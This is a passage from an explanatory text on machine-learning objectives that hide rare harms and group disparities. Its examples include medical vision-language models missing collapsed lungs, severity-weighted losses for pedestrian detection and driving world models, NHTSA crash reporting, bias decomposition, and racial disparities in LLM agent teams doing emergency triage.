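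More recent models have similar problems. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five models that can read images and text to answer 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The questions covered seven findings equally often, and 432 of the X-rays showed collapsed lungs. Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, detected none of the collapsed lungs and often described the lungs as healthy in fluent medical language.

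Those two models failed to use information they had about the condition. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal values, could identify collapsed lungs even though the models' answers never did. Their weakness was still visible in the average score, however, since their overall accuracy was 53.4 and 51.8 per cent, barely better than guessing.

The two most accurate models are a better example of differences that are lost in an average. MedGemma-4B answered 69.8 per cent of all questions correctly, and Lingshu-7B answered 62.0 per cent. But MedGemma found only 38 per cent of the collapsed lungs, while Lingshu found 67 per cent. A hospital that chose by overall accuracy would pick the model that missed nearly twice as many collapsed lungs. Frequency can't explain this, because each finding had the same number of cases.

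Lingshu also raised more false alarms. On a second set of X-rays, where radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, Lingshu found 86 per cent of the collapsed lungs and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the X-rays without one. MedGemma found 47 per cent and wrongly flagged 5 per cent. Which model is better depends on how many unnecessary checks a hospital would accept to avoid missing one collapsed lung.

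## Changing the objective so that rare harm counts

An engineer who finds that an objective neglects rare harm can give dangerous moments more weight, or train the model on its worst moments or its worst-served group. The engineer can also reject any model that exceeds a stated limit on harm. If the system only raises alerts, changing the level of risk that triggers one may be enough.

### Weights, tails and worst groups

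The simplest remedy multiplies each example's loss by a weight wᵢ that reflects how bad an error would be:

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In the earlier example, model A was slightly better than model B in 999,990 routine moments and far worse in 10 near-misses, and training would produce B if each near-miss had a weight above about 29. The weight multiplies the gradient as well as the loss. With a weight of 100, one near-miss affects the parameter update as much as 100 routine moments with the same gradient, which can make training erratic.

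Weights require someone to identify the dangerous moments first. Conditional value at risk, a measure used in finance, doesn't. It averages the loss over only the worst k of the n examples:

CVaR = (1/k) × (sum of the k largest losses)

Gradient descent can minimise this by adjusting a cut-off t along with the model's parameters, because the same quantity equals the lowest value over t of

t + (1/k) Σᵢ max(Lᵢ − t, 0)

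Suppose every routine moment has the same loss, 0.100 for A and 0.101 for B. If k is at least 10, the worst k moments include all the near-misses, and their losses add up to 40 + 0.100(k − 10) for A and 5 + 0.101(k − 10) for B. B has the lower total if k is below about 35,000, or 3.5 per cent of all moments, so an engineer who averaged over the worst 5 per cent would still get A.

A further problem is that real routine moments vary. If annotators mislabel 1,000 of them and each has a loss of 5 as a result, the worst 10 moments contain no near-misses. Conditional value at risk selects the moments when the model is most wrong, which need not be the most dangerous.

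Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the examples into groups and chooses the model whose worst group does best:

minimise over f: max over groups g of (average loss of f in g)

Training usually keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. The table shows all three objectives applied to the two models.

| Objective | Model A | Model B | Training selects |
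|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.1000 | 0.1010 | A |
| Near-misses weighted by 100 | 0.1040 | 0.1015 | B |
| Worst 1,000 moments (0.1%) | 0.139 | 0.105 | B |
| Worst 50,000 moments (5%) | 0.1008 | 0.1011 | A |
| Worst group | 4.0 | 0.5 | B |

Group DRO selects B however rare near-misses are, and nobody has to choose a weight. But it compares models only by their loss on their worst group. It would select a model C with a loss of 0.49 on near-misses and 0.48 on routine moments over B, even though C's loss on routine moments would be nearly five times as high as B's. The method also needs group labels, and here the worst group's average loss comes from only ten examples.

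### Limits on harm

Even with weights, a large enough gain in routine driving can outweigh the harm. An engineer could instead require an average loss of at most 1 on near-misses, which would rule out A however well it drove the rest of the time.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) explains why the limit has to be explicit. If two models score equally well but one causes a harm that the objective doesn't measure, the algorithm may return either. If the harmful model scores slightly better, the algorithm will often return it.

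Their example is a model that predicts job applicants' aptitude from a résumé score. There are two equally large groups, with an average aptitude of 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Aptitude varies within each group with a standard deviation of 1, and the résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise of the same size. The line with the lowest squared error is

ŷ = (2/3)x

An average member of the first group has a score of 1 but a prediction of 0.67, a third of a point too low. An average member of the second has a prediction of −0.67, a third of a point too high. The groups are the same size, the labels are correct, and infinite data would give the same line. A curve does slightly better than the line, which the paper treats as the best function of any shape, but the curve still leaves a gap of about 0.65 points between the groups' average errors, compared with 0.67 for the line. The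 gap comes from the objective, because squared error rewards pulling uncertain predictions towards the overall average. A model that knew each applicant's group could avoid this, but résumés often don't state it.

In 2019 Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed limits of the form

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a(D) is the model that algorithm a produces from it, and g measures harm, with any value above zero being unacceptable. For a pedestrian detector, g could be the percentage of pedestrians it fails to detect in near-misses, minus 1 per cent. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm must have at most a 5 per cent chance of returning a model for which g is above zero.

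The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate model that scores well and seems likely to respect the limit. It then applies a standard statistical test to the other part to calculate how harmful the candidate could plausibly be. If that figure is too high, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model.

The test requires a lot of data when harm is rare. Suppose a candidate detector misses nobody in the near-misses held back for testing. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its true miss rate is at most 1 per cent, an engineer needs 299 near-misses, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. With ten near-misses, a perfect result is still compatible with a true miss rate of 26 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools Thomas and colleagues use, makes weaker assumptions, and using it would require nearly 15,000 near-misses. If ten near-misses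 occur in every million moments, collecting even 299 would take about 30 million recorded moments.

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Algorithms had to improve the rule for how much insulin the patient injects before a meal. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to coma or death. An ordinary algorithm's objective penalised low blood sugar, especially at dangerous levels, yet the algorithm often returned rules that made low blood sugar more common. It picked the rule with the best estimated performance, and because data were limited, that estimate could be badly wrong. Their constrained algorithm never made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original rule with one to five months of data.

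The paper presents this as a proof of principle. Part of the advantage comes from keeping the old rule until there is strong evidence for a new one, which is safe only if the old rule is tolerable. The guarantee also assumes that future patients resemble those in the data, and it covers only the harms that someone specified.

### Alert thresholds in medicine

Many medical models estimate a patient's risk, and the hospital then decides how high the risk must be before the system alerts a doctor. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed case. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, because it is wasted if the patient is well. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × c_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice when

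p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed case costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have a risk of 2 per cent, 80 have a risk of 10 per cent and 20 have a risk of 60 per cent. On average, 38 of them are ill. In the table, each false alarm counts as 1 and each missed case as 19.

| Alert if risk is above | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Total cost |
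|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 26 | 8 | 502 |
| 5% | 20 | 18 | 80 | 422 |
| 1% | 38 | 0 | 962 | 962 |

The 5 per cent threshold has the lowest cost, although it produces four false alarms for every case it finds and misses nearly half the cases. Finding more cases at a reasonable cost would require a model that better distinguishes patients who are cases from those who are not.

A hospital can change the threshold without retraining, and different wards can use different ones. A flexible model trained with a weight of 19 on ill patients gives much the same alerts at a threshold of 50 per cent. The weight multiplies the predicted odds by 19, so a true risk of 5 per cent becomes a prediction of 50 per cent. An engineer who applies both the weight and the 5 per cent threshold counts the harm of missing an ill patient twice, and the system will alert doctors to patients with a risk as low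 as 0.3 per cent.

The threshold works only if the predicted risks are accurate for every group. In the earlier oximeter example, the model predicted a 6 per cent risk for patients whose true risk was 15 per cent. If the threshold were 10 per cent, the system would never flag them.

A hospital can also use this weighting of errors to choose between models. In the earlier comparison on outlined X-rays, Lingshu found more collapsed lungs than MedGemma but raised more false alarms. If a miss is counted as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, Lingshu is the better choice when more than about 2.6 per cent of the X-rays show a collapsed lung.

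### Training with pedestrians in danger

An early attempt to apply severity weights to pedestrian detection came from Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*. They gave each pedestrian a criticality score κ between 0 and 1. Two-thirds of the score depends on how soon the car and the pedestrian could collide if both moved in the most unfortunate way possible, and one-third depends on the distance between them. They then put κ into the focal loss, which many detectors use to concentrate training on difficult examples:

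L = −α(1 − p)^(γ − κ) × ln(p)

Here p is the detector's confidence in the right answer, and α and γ are fixed, with γ = 2. Since 1 − p is less than 1, a higher κ makes the loss larger.

They fine-tuned two detectors with this loss and tested them on 159 pedestrians who were within 20 metres of the car and could have collided with it within 1.7 seconds. The share detected rose from 88.1 to 90.6 per cent for one detector and from 91.8 to 95.0 per cent for the other. These gains could be due to chance, since they amount to only four more people for the first detector and five for the second. Results for other pedestrians hardly changed. The team couldn't assess how dangerous the false alarms were, because a false alarm involves no real pedestrian whose distance from the car could be measured.

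The formula may also limit the gain. It multiplies the ordinary focal loss by 1/(1 − p)^κ, where p is the detector's confidence. For a pedestrian in the greatest danger, this factor is 2 when p is 0.5, but only 1.02 when p is 0.02. Pedestrians the detector misses completely therefore get almost no extra weight.

Two papers from September 2026 apply the idea to predicting movement. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* forecasts where pedestrians will be over the next 2.4 seconds. Its loss is the squared error in each coordinate, multiplied by 1.2 if the error exceeds 1 metre. In a test of 59,095 forecasts at one German junction, this reduced the number of forecasts with an average error above 1 metre from 247 to 161.

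Like average displacement error, this weight does not depend on whether the pedestrian is in danger. The average error also fell, from 21 to 19 centimetres, which is a little suspicious because extra weight on large errors would normally reduce accuracy elsewhere. Differences between training runs may explain part of the improvement. Many of the forecasts also overlap in time, so the 86 avoided errors may involve only a few pedestrians. The paper warns that its results are not evidence of fewer crashes.

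Guo and Langari (2026), in *CorrRisk-WM*, deal with near-misses more directly. For each of 16 possible paths for the car, their model predicts whether another road user will enter the space around the path, or come within 0.5, 1 or 2 metres of it. They calculate the labels from recordings of real traffic. A path that the driver didn't take may have led to a near-miss, so even an uneventful recording can supply examples of danger. This is a clever way to make up for the shortage of near-misses, but it assumes that other road users would have moved in the same way whatever the car did.

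On 29,176 recorded scenes, the paths Guo and Langari's system chose overlapped with another road user in 4.88 per cent of cases, compared with 5.31 to 8.07 per cent for four simpler methods. These are not real crash rates, because recorded road users can't react to the car. Guo and Langari tested the model with several parts removed, but never without the near-miss loss, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

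Engineers can also create dangerous situations in a simulator. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated vehicles to make a self-driving program crash, but only where the crash was physically avoidable. The vehicles were guided by a risk predictor, trained with a much larger weight on collisions than on other moments. Further training on the resulting scenarios consistently reduced the driving programs' crash rates in simulation.

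### Driving models that learn from crashes

A world model is a program that predicts what will happen next in a scene. In driving, it can use a camera picture and a planned path to generate a video of the next few seconds, which another program then checks for collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, shows that such a model can perform badly if it has learned almost entirely from safe driving.

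Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that survived a danger. Driving datasets contain some risky moments, but the driver nearly always brakes or swerves in time. A model trained on them therefore learns what follows a dangerous moment almost entirely from cases that ended well.

The researchers tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents. They gave each model one picture from shortly before the collision and the path that the car took, but no information about how other road users would move. People who didn't know which model had made each video recorded whether it showed a collision. Given a picture from half a second before the real impact, Vista predicted 9 per cent of the collisions and GEM 12 per cent.

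In the generated videos, the car most often avoided the collision by slowing down or stopping, although its given path led straight into the crash. In other videos, the gap to the vehicle ahead never closed, or the other vehicle vanished. In one case, a van crossing the car's path disappeared in Vista's video, and the car stopped in GEM's.

The team trained its own model on 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos. Most of the MM-AU clips showed a crash, and the rest showed ordinary driving earlier in the same videos. After the team repeated clips of turning cars to balance the manoeuvres, crashes made up 41 per cent of the training examples.

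The team also changed the loss. A video generator's ordinary loss compares the generated and real videos at every location and weights all locations equally, so roads, buildings and sky dominate it. The new loss gives extra weight to the areas that contain other road users:

loss = Σ (1 + b) × (generated − real)²

The sum runs over all locations in a compressed version of the video. The value of b is positive where a box around a road user appears and close to zero elsewhere. The full formula also includes a factor for the amount of noise in the training example.

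| | Vista | GEM | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions predicted 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions, ordinary clips from the accident dataset | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| False collisions, routine driving dataset | At most 1% | At most 1% | At most 1% |

The difference in predicted collisions is far too large to be chance. The difference in false collisions could be chance, because it is only 4 of 50 clips (8 per cent) against 1 of 50 (2 per cent). The ordinary clips from the accident dataset look like the crash videos, so if the new model had merely learned to associate dashcam footage with crashes, it would have predicted collisions in most of these ordinary clips.

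The team then tested the models on pictures from a real van. In February and March 2026, they pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the van's path in six trials, some in snow and some with the dummy emerging from behind a parked vehicle. A person drove the van at low speed. Afterwards the team chose ten pictures from each trial, five from before the dummy began to cross and five from the crossing itself. Each world model generated one video of the van driving on and another of it braking, and a fixed formula scored the two:

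score = S × (5T + 5P + 2C)/12

Every term lies between 0 and 1. P rewards appropriate progress and C rewards comfort. T falls if the van comes within 1 metre of someone, so the formula penalises near-misses. S is 1 unless the van comes within half a metre of someone. It then drops to 0.5 or less, and is lower if this happens early in the video.

| Correct choices | Before the crossing (drive on) | During the crossing (brake) |
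|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| New model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The new model made all three of its errors in the last picture before the dummy began to move, by choosing to brake slightly early. Vista usually chose to drive on towards the dummy. In one of the crossing pictures, driving on scored 0.06 and braking scored 0.98 with the new model's videos, compared with 0.75 and 0.59 with Vista's. The scoring formula was the same for both, so a penalty for near-misses achieves little if the model can't predict them.

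Sixty pictures from six staged trials are modest evidence, especially because the team selected them by hand. The new model also takes about 23 seconds to generate each video, which is far too slow for a moving car, and its view is limited to what is in front of the van.

The new system predicts collisions much better, but the results don't show that the new loss is responsible. The team changed the training data and the loss together, and the new model differs from Vista and GEM in other ways too. The test accidents also came from the same collection as the new model's training videos, though not from the same clips. The team trained a version without the new loss, but used it only to test how closely generated road users follow a prescribed path. The new loss improved this, most clearly for pedestrians. To separate the effects of the data and the loss on collision prediction, the team would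 have to train on each dataset with each loss and compare how many collisions the four versions predict.

The data probably mattered more than the weighting. The team scales b so that its squares add up to 1 over the whole clip in each channel of the compressed video. If road users fill 1 per cent of the clip, the published formula gives their locations only about 4 per cent more weight on average. Crashes went from almost none of the training examples to 41 per cent, which, like a weight in the loss, gives them far more influence than their frequency on real roads would.

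False alarms would matter much more in everyday use than in these tests. Suppose 100 of every million moments come just before a collision. If the new model kept its detection rate, it would predict 86 of those collisions. It would also predict about 10,000 collisions that were not going to happen if its false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, or about 80,000 if the rate were 8 per cent. A car that braked hard at every predicted collision would endanger the traffic behind it.

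### Weights that fade in large networks

Giving rare harm extra weight can lose its effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but that their effect fades with more passes through the data if the network can classify every training example correctly.

A small example shows why. Suppose a model must place a boundary between a safe moment at position 0 and a dangerous one at position 10, and errors on the dangerous one have weight w. With an exponential loss, which behaves like the usual loss once the model fits both examples well, the best boundary is at

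t = 5 − ln(w)/(2a)

Here a is the steepness of the model's output, which keeps growing during training because a steeper output lowers the loss on examples the model already gets right. With a weight of 29, the boundary is at 1.6 when a is 0.5, so the model treats most positions as dangerous. The boundary moves to 4.7 when a reaches 5 and to 4.97 when a reaches 50. It approaches the midpoint between the two examples, where it would have been without any weight.

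*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provides a theory of this effect for deep networks. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022; ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation) extends the pessimistic conclusion to methods that keep adjusting the weights during training, such as group DRO.

Using a larger network with the ordinary loss doesn't help either. In a simulation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), the best average error was 9.0 per cent, but the worst group's error stayed above 48 per cent at every model size.

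Byrd and Lipton found that regularisation restores some of the weights' influence. They object that this is an odd way to control that influence, since an engineer who wants the effect of a weight of 29 has no rule for how much regularisation to use. Stopping training early can also help, although it may leave rare cases poorly learned. The method in *Importance Tempering* (2022) changes how the network turns its outputs into probabilities, and the paper reports higher accuracy for the worst group even in very large models. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also describes the method as effective. However, *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) shows in theory that an adjustment based on group size can reduce the worst group's error while increasing the majority's.

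The fading matters most for classifiers that pass many times over a fairly small dataset. A video generator never reproduces its training clips perfectly, so its weights should keep some influence. Lyssenko and colleagues fine-tuned their detectors for only about four passes, and Wilson and colleagues only partly narrowed the gap by weighting darker-skinned pedestrians. An engineer who adds weights needs to check their effect at the end of training on new examples of the rare case, because a network that has fitted every training example will do equally well on those examples with or without the weights.

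### Choosing the numbers

All these methods require at least one choice that driving records or patient files can't settle. Guo and Langari set their weights by hand. When their system chooses a path, it gives a weight of 0.55 to the risk of entering another road user's space, 0.30 to near-misses, 0.10 to progress along the route and 0.05 to sideways position. The Wisconsin team took the weights 5, 5 and 2 from NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark, so the benchmark designers' judgement now helps determine when a different system brakes. Group DRO needs no weights, but someone has to decide which groups count. Leaving every weight at 1 is also a choice, usually one that nobody has defended.

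Constraints make the judgement easier for outsiders to examine. Thomas and colleagues designed their method so that a doctor could define the harm and choose an acceptable probability of exceeding the limit without knowing how the algorithm works. Most people would find it easier to discuss a limit of one missed pedestrian in 100 near-misses than a weight of 29 in a loss function. For medical alerts, a hospital could ask doctors and patients how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more case, which is the ratio the threshold formula requires.

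## Testing a model and tracing a disparity to its source

A high overall test score can hide a disparity between groups. Suppose a model is right in 98 per cent of cases for a group that makes up 95 per cent of the test data, and in 70 per cent of cases for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 70 = 96.6 per cent. A second model is right in 99 per cent of cases for the large group and 52 per cent for the small one, for an overall accuracy of 96.65 per cent. A team that compares only overall accuracy would choose the second model, even though on yes-or-no questions it does little better than a coin flip for the small group.

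### Averages and benchmarks

An overall error rate only loosely limits the error rate for any one group. The group's error rate can't exceed the overall rate divided by the group's share of the test. If 3.4 per cent of all answers are wrong, a group that makes up 5 per cent of the test could have an error rate of 3.4/5, or 68 per cent. A group that makes up 3 per cent could get a wrong answer every time.

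Reporting results by group solves this only if the test includes enough people from each group. If a model is right for 14 of 20 people, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. Ferrara finds that auditors who compare such figures with a fixed threshold often raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. His alternative uses one statistical test for small groups and another for large ones, and calculates the smallest gap an audit could detect in a group of a given size.

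Benchmarks can also underrepresent some of the people a system will encounter. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this evaluation bias with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs did far worse on dark-skinned women. A program that got every dark-skinned woman wrong could still have scored 95.6 per cent on one common benchmark. Developers later began testing on more balanced collections of faces. Driving datasets that don't record who uses a wheelchair still have a similar gap, and a test set taken from the same recordings as the training data will lack the same people.

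### Near-misses in official crash figures

Official crash figures also serve as a test, because they help regulators judge cars already on the road. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies to report certain crashes under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order took effect in June 2025 and applies for three years from its issue that April. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. A crash must be reported only if the system was on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

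| Event | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | Report the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | Report the next month if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |
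| Near-miss without any impact | No report | No report |

The tow-away exemption for driver assistance was new in 2025. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* argues that the government should strengthen the programme instead of scaling it back.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes damage, injury or death. A car that makes another vehicle crash counts as involved even if nothing touches it. But if a pedestrian jumps clear of a car and breaks a wrist in the fall, that appears not to count as a crash, because the car hit nobody.

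In May 2026, NHTSA reviewed 14 public comments on the programme and kept the rules as they were. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives burden as the reason for not requiring near-miss reports. That burden could be large. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable automated-driving crashes a year and allows two hours for each report. If near-misses were 100 times as common and took as long to write up, companies would spend more than a million hours a year on them, compared with about 19,000 hours for the whole programme now. However, NHTSA notes that automated vehicles tend to have advanced recording equipment, so companies could probably count many near-misses automatically.

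The programme doesn't collect total mileage either, so its crash counts can't be turned into crash rates. NHTSA describes the programme as an early-warning system for defects and says the agency can still investigate incidents that involve no crash. NHTSA plans to write the order into permanent regulations, so the rules may change. The Office of Management and Budget also lists a planned rulemaking in which NHTSA would identify "metrics to predict and to track safety outcomes" for automated driving.

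Researchers who want to count near-misses have to measure them in other ways. A common measure is time to collision:

time to collision = distance between the two road users / speed at which they are closing

A car 15 metres from a pedestrian and approaching at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Lyssenko and colleagues applied their limit of 1.7 seconds to a worst-case version of this measure. Post-encroachment time is the delay between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. If a car passes through a spot 0.8 seconds after a pedestrian leaves it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

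Neither measure, in its simple form, would flag a car that passes 10 centimetres from a child on the kerb, because their paths never cross. Measuring the smallest distance between them would flag it. The count of near-misses therefore depends on the measure and the limit chosen, and it is still a proxy for injuries. Before relying on it, a researcher should check that cars with more near-misses also have more crashes.

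### Sampling, measurement, learning, evaluation and decision

After a test reveals a disparity, the team still has to find its source. Suresh and Guttag describe a system as a chain of functions. In their notation, X and Y are what the team cares about, such as a patient's condition and whether she is having a heart attack, while X′ and Y′ are what the records contain.

| Function | What it does | Bias that arises there | What a remedy changes |
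|---|---|---|---|
| s | Picks a sample from the population | Representation | Who is in the data |
| r and t | Turn X into X′ and Y into Y′ | Measurement | How people measure or label |
| f | Predicts Y′ from X′ | Aggregation, learning | The model, its training or its objective |
| k | Turns predictions into a test score | Evaluation | The test data or the measures reported |
| h | Turns a prediction and other circumstances into a decision | Deployment | How people use the output |

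Historical bias comes before all of these because it is in X and Y themselves. A team may be able to counter it by designing s to deliberately over-sample or under-sample.

In these terms, the heart-attack model's fault was in s, and the hiring model's was in t, which turned a candidate's suitability into a prejudiced rating. Adding women to the data changed s in both cases, but it left t unchanged, so the women added to the hiring data also received prejudiced ratings.

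The two faults also produce different test results. If the heart-attack labels are correct, the test will show a higher miss rate for women. The hiring model may have equal error rates for men and women, because the test compares its predictions with the same prejudiced ratings it was trained on. The only sign of a problem would be how few women the model recommends, and even that wouldn't prove the ratings wrong.

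The labels in the heart-attack example could easily be biased too. If "had a heart attack" means "a doctor diagnosed one", and doctors miss more heart attacks in women, then t, which maps the true outcome to its label, also contributes to the disparity. Suresh and Guttag point out that collecting data on more people is a remedy only if the measurements are acceptable to begin with.

### Noise, bias and variance

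Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a disparity by the kind of error instead of the stage. For any group g,

average error = N_g + B_g + V_g

The noise N is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available inputs. The bias B has a narrow meaning here. It measures how far the model's typical prediction, over many possible training sets, is from that best prediction. The variance V measures how much the predictions change from one training set to another. The disparity between two groups is then

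|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, with these average squared errors:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | Better inputs |
| Bias | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Another model |
| Variance | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | More data |
| Total | 4.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 | |

Ten times as much data would reduce the variance to roughly a tenth, which would halve the disparity to 2.25. A more flexible model could remove the difference in bias, though it might increase the variance again. The last 1.0, the difference in noise, would remain until the hospital recorded something new, such as whether patients have help at home. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal errors for both only if it gets more information or does worse than it could for one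 of them. Here, forcing equality without new inputs would add at least 1.0 to group A's error. Chen and colleagues consider such trade-offs hard to justify in medicine.

For yes-or-no predictions, the formula must subtract variance where the model's usual answer is wrong, because variation between training sets sometimes makes the answer right and so reduces the error.

Teams can estimate variance by retraining the model on random samples of their data. The other two parts are harder, because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains, nobody usually knows what the best possible classifier would predict. Chen and colleagues get part of the way with a learning curve, which describes how a group's error falls as the number of training examples n grows:

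error = αn^(−β) + δ

The constant δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, so it combines noise with any lasting bias. If δ is 10 per cent and β is 0.5, a group whose error is 20 per cent with 1,000 examples would reach 15 per cent with 4,000 and 12.5 per cent with 16,000. A team can fit this curve to smaller samples of its own data before paying for more data.

Their medical test used notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. A model read the notes from each patient's first 48 hours and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital, with an AUROC of 0.81. Its error differed significantly between five ethnic groups, but larger groups did not always have lower error. Hispanic patients, 3.4 per cent of the total, had the lowest error, below that of White patients, who made up 71 per cent. Patients recorded as "other" had the highest. Some of the gaps shrank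 as the training set grew.

The researchers then looked for kinds of patient whose error rates differed especially widely between ethnic groups. The rates ranged from 12 to 30 per cent among cancer patients and from 5 to 20 per cent among heart patients. The researchers suggest collecting more data or more variables on such patients, but did not try it. The highest and lowest rates may be partly due to chance. Only about 570 of all the patients were Asian, for example, and only a fraction of those had cancer.

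The benefit of more examples was clearer in income data. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed fell by 40 per cent. The fitted curves suggest that more data would help but would not be enough, because even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and 8 points in false alarms.

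Chen and colleagues leave biased labels out of their analysis, so it can miss disparities that come from the labels. In the hiring case, noise, bias and variance could all be equal for men and women even if the assessors' ratings were biased, because the formula measures error against those ratings.

### Checking one stage at a time

Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, recommend that a team guess which choice caused a disparity, try an alternative, test again and repeat. Suresh and Guttag give no checklist of remedies because they don't want to imply that one list could suit every system. But some checks depend on others: error rates mean little if the labels are wrong, so it makes sense to examine the test and the labels before retraining.

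| Stage | Check | The fault may be here if |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Collect more test examples of the group | The gap disappears |
| Labels and inputs | Compare a sample of records with a better measurement | The records are less accurate for one group |
| Sampling | Train on a quarter, half and all of the group's examples | Its error on new examples is still falling |
| Learning algorithm | Train for longer, or relax regularisation or clipping | The gap narrows |
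| Model | Add capacity or a missing input, or train on the group alone | The group's error falls even on its training examples |
| Objective | Test models that the team rejected for a slightly higher average loss | One of them serves the group much better |
| Use | Compare the model's outputs with people's decisions | The gap is wider in the decisions |

Comparing a model's performance on its training data with its performance on new data can narrow the search before any retraining. If a detector finds 98 per cent of the wheelchair users in its training pictures but only 60 per cent of those in new pictures, the training set probably has too few wheelchair users, or the new pictures look different. If it finds 60 per cent in both, more pictures alone are unlikely to help much, and the team should look at the algorithm, the model and the objective.

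People who know the stages can still find it hard to trace a harm to its source. Black and colleagues gave 37 students who had already taken a machine-learning course a 45-minute lecture on how each stage can cause harm. The students then worked in small teams to trace a harm of their choice. One team, studying child-welfare predictions, blamed disparities affecting Black families on a form that offered only "White", "Black" and "Other" as options for race, although the researchers saw no plausible way for the form to cause those disparities. Several teams gave "biased data" as the cause and "more comprehensive data collection" as the remedy. The exercise lasted only 30 minutes and had no comparison group. Working engineers with more time might do better.

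After the lender Upstart agreed to an inquiry into racial disparities in its lending model, investigators searched a single stage of the model's development, trying many combinations of input features. They found a less discriminatory but less accurate version, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model. Black and colleagues think that searching all the stages might have found a good alternative sooner, but nobody has tested this on the Upstart model.

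### Whether a remedy must match the source

In the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, replacing the label removed most of the bias, which adding more patients with the old label would not have done. This supports the claim that a remedy must match the stage where the bias arose. The earlier example of two pedestrian detectors contradicts that claim, because changing either the data or the objective reversed the choice between them. Suresh and Guttag also accept that more balanced data can reduce a disparity that comes from learning.

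*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026), a study of clinical AI teams, helps to reconcile these results. The researchers gave 120 real emergency cases to teams of five copies of a language model. Each copy, or agent, first assessed the patient independently. The agents then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. The researchers prepared versions of each case that differed only in the patient's stated race. They tested five models and four rules for which agents could read each other's answers, 20 combinations in all.

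In every combination, the teams gave the Black version of a patient more urgent care on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 levels on a five-level scale of urgency. The researchers then tried to remove this gap at different points.

| Change | Where it acts | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the final step to be fair | Final step | Changed by at most about 0.02, with no consistent direction |
| Remove words about race from what the final step reads | Final step | Changed by at most about 0.02, with no consistent direction |
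| Tell the agents and the final step to correct their own bias | Every step | Wider in 17 of 20 combinations |
| Remove race before any agent reads the case | Input | Zero by design |
| Give each agent a version with a different race or none | Input | 67 to 94 per cent narrower if every agent reads all the others |

Removing the mention of race at the final step failed because race had already affected the agents' numerical clinical ratings. If an agent rates the Black version of a patient one level more urgent, the final step receives that rating whether or not its input mentions the patient's race.

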